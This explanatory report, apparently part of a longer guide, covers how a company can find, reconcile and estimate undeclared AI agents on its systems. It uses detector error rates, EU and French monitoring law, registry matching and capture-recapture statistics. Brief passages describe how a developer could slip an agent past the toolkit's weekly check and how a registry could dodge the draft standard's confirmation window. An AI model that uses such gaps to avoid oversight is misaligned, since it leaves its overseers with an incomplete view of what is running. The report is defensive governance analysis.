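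If *p* is the share of computers with an undeclared agent, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of clean computers it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are correct is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With these rates, fewer than half of alerts are correct when fewer than about 2.2 per cent of computers have an undeclared agent. A company doesn't know *p* in advance, but it can estimate the share of correct alerts by checking a random sample of all alerts.

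If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, the first company needs about 107 hours and the second about 41, which is manageable for both. At the first company, 70 per cent of alerts point to a real undeclared agent, so it is reasonable to send notices without checking each alert, provided that they are polite and say the finding may be wrong. Only 18 per cent do at the second company, so an analyst should check each alert before a notice is sent. Automatic enrolment there would add 199 false entries to the registry along with 45 real ones.

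Cutting off access is harder to justify. At the first company, cutting it off after every alert would disrupt 190 people who have no undeclared agent, or 0.42 for every agent stopped. At the second, it would disrupt 4.4 such people for every agent stopped, so the benefit of stopping an agent would have to be more than 4.4 times the harm of wrongly cutting off one person. That might be the case on computers that control payments, but not on most others. Neither company could justify isolating computers on these alerts alone, because even a correct alert shows only that an undeclared agent exists.

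A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose the second company follows up each alert with another test that has the same error rates. That test would flag about 40 of the 45 real agents and 4 of the 199 clean computers, so about 91 per cent of the confirmed alerts would be right. But two tests that look for the same behaviour will tend to make the same mistakes. If installing a JavaScript package causes a false alert in one, it may well cause one in the other. Asking the employee is a better second check because the answer doesn't come from the same traces.

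This arithmetic doesn't apply to a ban on a named product. Microsoft's OpenClaw policy goes to every managed Windows device, whether or not a detector has flagged it, and has no effect on devices without OpenClaw. The risk is that someone needs the product, which administrators can find out by asking before they turn on the block.

### What the law lets an employer collect

Scanning employees' computers is a form of monitoring. Canale and Soulis discuss the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and French employment law, which they consider among the strictest frameworks. Suppose Harbour Travel has an office in Lyon with 80 employees.

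Under the GDPR, the company needs a legal basis for the scans, most likely its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure (Article 6(1)(f)). A public authority can't rely on that basis when performing its official tasks. Consent is a poor choice because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, and ticking the box on a notice only records that they received the information.

Article 5(1)(c) limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. This is why Canale and Soulis's detector records which tools people have and never their prompts or files. Even so, hourly records of active tools show when each person works with an agent, with up to 1,760 observations per person a year (eight scans a day over 220 working days). Leaving names out of the report doesn't make it anonymous, because a laptop usually belongs to one person.

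Article 13 requires the company to inform employees when it collects their data. If the scans are likely to put people's rights at high risk, Article 35 requires a written assessment of whether they are necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that hourly scans of every laptop need this assessment.

Under French law, employers must tell employees before using a device to collect personal information about them. Companies with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council before introducing ways to monitor employees' activity. Article L1121-1 of the Labour Code requires any restriction on employees' rights to be justified by the task and proportionate to its aim. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would be enough.

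These rules allow silent scans as long as the company has told its employees about them in advance. Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, says that the scans run silently and that users "are not notified or affected". A company in France that switched them on without telling its employees first would probably break the law.

The stronger responses intrude more on privacy, because the certainty they require often comes from monitoring what people do. Defender has to inspect prompts and tool results before it can block a malicious instruction. Microsoft says the data Defender collects about agents includes user identifiers and may include a session's inputs and outputs, depending on how the developer set up the agent. A company can justify inspecting prompts to stop credential theft, but would have trouble justifying it merely to fill in an inventory, which needs only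 the names of the tools.

The notice may also help a company comply with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's training duty, which now requires organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Canale and Soulis think a notice about the company's AI policy is one such measure, though not enough by itself. However, they doubt that an employer counts as the deployer of a tool that an employee uses without permission.

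Before its first scan in Lyon, Harbour Travel would therefore need to tell the staff, consult the works council and probably write the assessment. It would also have to decide how long to keep the findings and who may search them. If managers could look up how many hours each person spends with a coding agent, the company would find it hard to argue that the scans were only for security.

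## Comparing the lists and estimating what all of them miss

In August 2026, a Fortune 500 company switched on CrowdStrike's agent discovery and found 18,000 AI agents active on its computers, of which it had approved 300. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened a conference keynote with those figures, but CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were unauthorised, according to Columbus.

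Subtracting 300 from 18,000 makes sense only if both figures count the same unit. The 18,000 figure probably counts an agent once for each machine it is on, because CrowdStrike detects only about 1,800 distinct AI applications across all its customers. If the 300 figure is counted the same way, at least 17,700 of the 18,000 agents lack approval. All 18,000 lack it if the approved agents run on cloud servers that the scan didn't cover.

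If the 300 are products, all 18,000 agents could be copies of products the company had approved. For example, 60 products installed on 300 computers each would make 18,000 copies. A list of 300 approved products would be surprisingly long, though, since Microsoft's software could recognise only 60 types of local agent in November. The 300 could also be projects that passed a review, each covering one agent or hundreds. Without knowing what was counted, an outsider can say only that between zero and 18,000 agents are unauthorised.

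Another of CrowdStrike's figures has the same problem. Columbus reports that the company estimates roughly 90 agents per employee, based on outside research it did not identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, which is tiny for the Fortune 500. The ratio probably counts something else, or includes agents that don't run on employees' computers.

### Choosing a matching key

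Once two lists count the same unit, reconciliation needs a matching key, the detail or combination of details that decides whether two entries describe the same agent. Each of the obvious keys fails in its own way:

| Matching key | Where it works | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Small companies with strict naming rules | One list has "Harbour Refunds" and the other "refund-bot" |
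| User + device + agent type | Products on employees' laptops | An employee gets a new laptop |
| Agent's own identity at the login service | Agents that request tokens in their own name | Agents that use a person's login or a static key have no such identity |
| Fingerprint calculated by a scanner | Repeated scans by the same tool | A detail used in the calculation changes |

In the example registry for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, two entries have a DID (a decentralised identifier, usually tied to a cryptographic key) and another has a fingerprint. According to Microsoft's documentation, a discovered agent has a DID only if someone has registered it with AgentMesh, the toolkit's identity service. Any other agent presumably has to be matched by fingerprint.

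The author of Harbour Travel's contract script could carefully fill in a registration form and still see the script reported as a shadow agent, because nobody knows a fingerprint until a scanner has calculated it. The company would have to copy the fingerprint into the entry after the first scan, and again if the fingerprint depended on the script's folder and the author moved the file.

When an agent's scan record isn't matched to its registry entry, the scan record looks like an undeclared agent and the registry entry looks like a missing one. Before investigating either, it helps to look for pairs of records with the same user, device or team, so that the same agent isn't investigated twice.

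### Three kinds of difference

Suppose Harbour Travel counts agents by user, device and type. Its registry lists 300, a scan finds 900, and 240 entries match. That leaves 660 agents that the scan found and nobody registered, and 60 that somebody registered and the scan didn't find. (These figures are invented, and the rest of the section uses them.)

Many of the 660 may be undeclared agents, but the list will also contain false alarms, leftovers from removed software and programs that the registry was never meant to cover. Some may be in another registry, such as Amazon's. Others may be newly registered. If Harbour Travel copies entries from an outside platform every Monday, an agent registered there on Tuesday will look undeclared for six days.

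It also matters who can edit the registry. The toolkit's weekly job compares the agents it finds with a file named known-agents.json and prints a warning if any are missing from the file. As written, the job apparently reads that file from the repository it is scanning. A developer who adds an agent to the repository could therefore list it in the file in the same change, and the job would not print a warning about it.

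The 60 agents that the scan didn't find need a different investigation. A team may have retired an agent without updating its entry, or never deployed it. The agent may run in a cloud that the scan doesn't cover, or only for a few minutes a day. If it runs on a laptop that was switched off during the scan, the scan provides no evidence about it, and the entry should be marked "not checked" instead of "not found". Deleting all 60 entries would remove some working agents from the registry, and the next scan to find them would report them as undeclared.

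The 240 matches still need checking because their details may conflict. If the registry and the sensor list different software versions, the sensor is probably right. If they list different owners, the sensor may only have recorded whoever was logged in, so the registry is the better guide. Permissions are best checked in the system that enforces them. The registry lists a limit of £200 per refund for the refund agent, but if the booking system allows £2,000, the agent can refund that much.

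Automatically replacing the registry's details with the scanner's would be a mistake here. It would change the recorded limit to £2,000 and remove the conflict, so nobody would ask who had raised the limit. Someone should first find out whether the increase was authorised, then correct either the registry entry or the booking system.

### Ninety-five points for a trip planner

Harbour Travel can't investigate 660 agents at once, so it needs an order. The toolkit gives each unregistered agent a risk score on a scale from 0 to 100. Consider the trip planner that a Harbour Travel developer built with CrewAI. Suppose that it has no identity or owner and that 40 days have passed without anyone governing it. Compare it with an unregistered MCP server that has an identity and an owner and has gone ungoverned for 10 days:

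| Factor | Trip planner | MCP server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cryptographic identity | 30 | 0 |
| No owner | 20 | 0 |
| Not in any registry | 20 | 20 |
| Type | 15 (high-risk) | 10 (medium-risk) |
| Time ungoverned | 10 (over 30 days) | 5 (7 to 30 days) |
| **Total** | **95 (critical)** | **35 (medium)** |

The trip planner's 95 is the highest total the published factors allow. Eighty of those points are for missing paperwork and how long it has been missing, and the other fifteen are for using CrewAI. None of the factors measures what an agent can reach. The trip planner might read only public timetables, while the MCP server might let agents delete the customer database.

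The score can also fall without any change in what the agent can do or access. If the developer registers the trip planner, gives it an identity and names an owner, only the 15 points for CrewAI should remain, a score the toolkit classes as low risk.

Another factor deducts 10 points when the scanner assigns low confidence to its identification of a program as an agent. This is sensible for ordering a queue, because analysts should check likely agents first, but it mixes how likely a program is to be an agent with how much harm it could do. Home-made scripts leave little evidence, so they are more likely to receive the deduction, even if they handle confidential contracts.

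The toolkit's choice is defensible, because the evidence its scanners collect often doesn't show an agent's permissions. The lack of an owner is easier to establish, and it does make an incident harder to handle. When Microsoft released the toolkit, it promised protection against ten risks listed by OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, including tool misuse and identity abuse. Other parts of the toolkit provide that protection while agents run, but only for agents that register with the toolkit.

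Harbour Travel would do better to sort the 660 agents by access first, putting those that can move money, delete data or read customer records at the top. It could then use the toolkit's score to order the agents within each group. If nobody knows what an agent can access, Harbour Travel should find that out first.

### Comparing other people's registries

A company that works with outside agents has to compare lists it doesn't control. Before Harbour Travel sends customers' details to a hotel's booking agent, it might look the agent up in several public registries. Chandra's draft standard, whose second version appeared in August 2026, describes how to compare the results without the registries' cooperation.

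Harbour Travel would start with a watch set, the agents it wants to check. Its software would query every registry about each agent, possibly from more than one country or network. It would record each result as *present* if the registry returns a usable record, *absent* if the registry explicitly reports that it has none, and *error* for anything else, such as a timeout or an unreadable reply.

The comparison excludes errors. A registry whose server is down provides no evidence about whether the agent exists, so counting the error as "absent" would create a false finding every time a server failed. If fewer than two registries return "present" or "absent", the result is "insufficient".

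The software then looks for three main kinds of disagreement. An *omission* means the agent is in one registry but not another. A *field divergence* means two registries give different values for a detail such as the agent's address or key. *Equivocation* means one registry gives different answers to different observers, such as one address to a visitor in Germany and another to one in the United States. Before comparing addresses, the software must put them into a standard form so that a capital letter in a domain name doesn't count as a disagreement.

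New records take time to spread, so the draft treats every disagreement as *suspected* at first. It becomes *confirmed* only if the software observes it again after a waiting period, which should be long enough for the slowest registry to update. With a waiting period of 24 hours, checks on the hotel's agent might go like this:

| | Monday 09:00 | Monday 15:00 | Tuesday 10:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
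| Registry A | Present | Present | Present |
| Registry B | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Registry C | Error | Present | Present |
| Finding | Suspected omission | Suspected omission | Confirmed omission |

A confirmed omission shows that the registries still differ after ordinary delays should have passed. It doesn't prove that anyone at Registry B withheld the record, because the hotel may never have registered there. Harbour Travel would have to ask the hotel or the registry why the record is missing.

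A registry can also legitimately give different answers in different countries, because data-protection rules may require it to send visitors to local servers. The August version lets a registry announce in advance which details vary by region or network. The software keeps the finding and records the announcement beside it, so a registry can't erase a finding by declaring that its answers vary. An announcement that answers vary by subscription level doesn't qualify, because an outsider couldn't check it independently.

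A dishonest host could exploit the waiting period. If the wait is 24 hours, a registry could serve a false address for 20 hours, correct it, and start again later without any finding ever being confirmed. The draft therefore requires the software to keep suspected findings, so that someone can notice a pattern. It also requires a signed record of every comparison, including those where the results agreed, to give others evidence that the checks took place.

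Chandra writes that agreement among sources is "worth exactly the independence among them". Three registries that copy the same feed will agree even where the feed is wrong. Comparison also can't show that an agent is missing if the agent isn't in the watch set, and a watch set taken from one registry will leave out every agent that registry leaves out.

Chandra submitted the proposal personally, as an individual draft, and the IETF has not adopted it. The page for its first version, from July, lists no intended status as a published standard. Chandra has released working code, but the draft reports no results from real registries, so it doesn't show how often the findings would be useful. Two of its rules would still improve an internal reconciliation with little effort. One is to count a failed check separately from an absence, and the other is to wait for the slower list to update before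 blaming anyone for a mismatch.

### Agents on neither list

Harbour Travel's two lists contain 960 different agents (300 + 900 − 240). Some agents will be on neither list, and their number can be estimated from the overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

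At Harbour Travel, registration takes the place of the mark and the scan is the second catch. The scan found 240 of the 300 registered agents, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of the unregistered ones, the 900 agents it found are 80 per cent of all agents, and the total is 900 ÷ 0.8 = 1,125. In general, if *n*₁ agents are on one list, *n*₂ on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is

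*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 300 × 900 / 240 = 1,125.

About 165 agents would therefore be on neither list:

| | Found by the scan | Not found | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Unregistered | 660 | 165 (estimated) | 825 |
| **Total** | **900** | **225** | **1,125** |

On this estimate, the registry covers 27 per cent of the total, the scan covers 80 per cent, and the two together cover 85 per cent. A standard formula for chance variation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1,070 to 1,180 for the total. The interval is narrow because it doesn't account for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong, which they may well be.

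*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four assumptions for estimating a population's size from two samples. The population must stay the same between samples. Marks must not be lost or misread. Appearing in one sample must not affect the chance of appearing in the other, and every member must have the same chance of being found. A company's agents could violate all four. People create and delete agents every day, the keys used to match records fail, and a home-made script is much harder to find than Claude Code.

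Errors in the lists matter too. Suppose that a careful review finds that 30 of the registry's entries are for retired agents, that 90 of the scan's finds aren't agents, and that 24 agents are on both lists but failed to match. The corrections have these effects:

| Correction | Calculation | Estimated total | On neither list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 × 900 / 240 | 1,125 | 165 |
| Remove 30 retired agents | 270 × 900 / 240 | 1,013 | 83 |
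| Remove 90 false finds | 300 × 810 / 240 | 1,013 | 143 |
| Add 24 missed matches | 300 × 900 / 264 | 1,023 | 87 |
| All three | 270 × 810 / 264 | 828 | 12 |

Each correction lowers the total by about a tenth, and together they cut the estimated number of agents on neither list from 165 to 12. Harbour Travel could have spent weeks looking for 165 hidden agents when clerical errors accounted for most of that number. It should finish reconciling the lists before estimating anything from them.

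### When registered agents are easier to find

Even with clean lists, the estimate is probably too low because it assumes that the scan finds registered and unregistered agents equally often. Registered agents are more likely to be well-known products on company laptops, which scanners recognise easily, while the contract script is both unregistered and hard to find.

Let *u* be the share of unregistered agents that the scan finds. It found 660, so there are 660/*u* unregistered agents and 300 + 660/*u* agents in total. If *u* is 0.8, the same as for registered agents, the total is again 1,125. If the scan finds only half of the unregistered agents, the total is 1,620, and 660 agents are on neither list.

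Statisticians usually express this difference as an odds ratio. The scan found 240 registered agents and missed 60, so its odds of finding one are 4 to 1. If its odds of finding an unregistered agent are 2 to 1, the odds ratio is 2. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give a formula for two lists which, rearranged, makes the number on neither list equal to 165 multiplied by the odds ratio:

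| Odds ratio | Share of unregistered agents found | On neither list | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 89% | 83 | 1,043 |
| 1 | 80% | 165 | 1,125 |
| 2 | 67% | 330 | 1,290 |
| 4 | 50% | 660 | 1,620 |
| 10 | 29% | 1,650 | 2,610 |

The two lists can't show which row is right, because every row contains the same 240, 60 and 660 agents. Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible range for the odds ratio and reporting the resulting range of totals. They did this for estimates of how many people in Brussels inject drugs. If Harbour Travel believed the odds ratio was between 1 and 4, it could report a range of 1,125 to 1,620 agents, widened to allow for chance, which would be easier to defend than a single figure.

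*On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes the same bias in public health and demography, where lists often overlap more than independent lists would, which leads to underestimates. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) tested how much dependence between lists could change an estimate of casualties. A small amount made little difference, while stronger dependence raised the estimate substantially, though by less than a factor of ten.

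The bias is worst when one list feeds the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in the hospital database and often report the same case to other registers. Security software such as Falcon Guardian can similarly register the agents it finds, and the toolkit's documentation tells users to register the shadow agents they discover.

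Suppose that Harbour Travel registers all 660 undeclared agents that its scan found and then compares the lists again. The registry now has 960 entries, and it includes all 900 agents in the scan. The formula gives 960 × 900 / 900 = 960, so the estimated number of agents on neither list falls from 165 to zero, even though nothing has happened to those agents. A company using this method must record how each entry reached the registry and leave entries that came from the scan out of the calculation.

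### When the lists barely overlap

The formula instead overestimates the total when agents on one list are especially unlikely to be on the other. Suppose Harbour Travel's registry filled up automatically with 300 cloud agents, the scan found 900 agents but covered only laptops, and three agents were on both lists. The formula would give 300 × 900 / 3 = 90,000 agents, an absurd result that arises because the two lists cover different places. The company would need to compare laptop agents in the registry with laptop agents in the scan, and estimate the number of cloud agents another way.

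Lists that overlap too little can still be useful if researchers allow for it. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater, 2021) combined job offers that employers had filed with Polish public employment offices and advertisements from a commercial job board, which is quite close to combining an operator's registry with independent evidence. Employers on one list were less likely to be on the other, so the researchers adapted the formula. They removed out-of-scope entries and matched employers by identifier first. Their results suggested that Poland's official survey missed about 10 to 15 per cent of employers with vacancies.

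CrowdStrike's story about 18,000 agents leaves out how many of the 300 approved agents the scan found, which would be more informative than the 17,700 in the headline. Even if both figures used the same unit, this method couldn't estimate the total without that number. If the scan found all 300, the estimate would be 18,000. If it found 150, the estimate would be 36,000.

### Improving the estimate

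Splitting the agents into groups helps if some kinds are easier to find than others. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances for everyone can bias the result in arbitrary ways. Suppose that Harbour Travel divides the same 300, 900 and 240 agents into commercial products and home-made agents:

| | Registered | Found by the scan | Both | Estimated total |
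| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial products | 280 | 800 | 235 | 953 |
| Home-made agents | 20 | 100 | 5 | 400 |
| **Sum of both groups** | **300** | **900** | **240** | **1,353** |

The estimated total rises from 1,125 agents to 1,353, and the estimated number on neither list rises from 165 to 393, of which 285 are home-made. The earlier estimates treated all agents alike, even though the scan found 84 per cent of registered products but only a quarter of registered home-made agents.

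The estimate for home-made agents depends on only five matches. With four, it would be 500, and with six, 333. Even within this group, people who register their scripts may write scripts that are easier to find.

A third source can test whether registered agents are easier for a scan to find. Suppose the bills for Harbour Travel's cloud account lead to 200 agents, 60 of them registered, and the scan had found 48 of the registered agents (80 per cent) and 70 of the 140 unregistered ones (50 per cent). Applying those rates to the whole company gives a total of 1,620 agents. But this assumes that agents on the company's bill are typical, and the contract script isn't on the bill.

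Harbour Travel could also test the scan by planting, say, 50 harmless scripts on randomly chosen laptops, without telling the team that runs the scanner, and counting how many it finds. If it found 12 (24 per cent), the estimate of about 400 home-made agents would look reasonable. If it found 30 (60 per cent), the same calculation would give only about 178. The scripts should resemble real agents, so they should vary in the services they use and in how long they run. Planting only five-second scripts would make almost any hourly scan look ineffective.

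All these methods estimate only the number of agents that had some chance of being found. If the analyst moves the contract checker to Zapier, a laptop scan has no chance of finding it, however often Harbour Travel repeats the scan. The figures of 1,125, 1,353 and 1,620 all exclude it.
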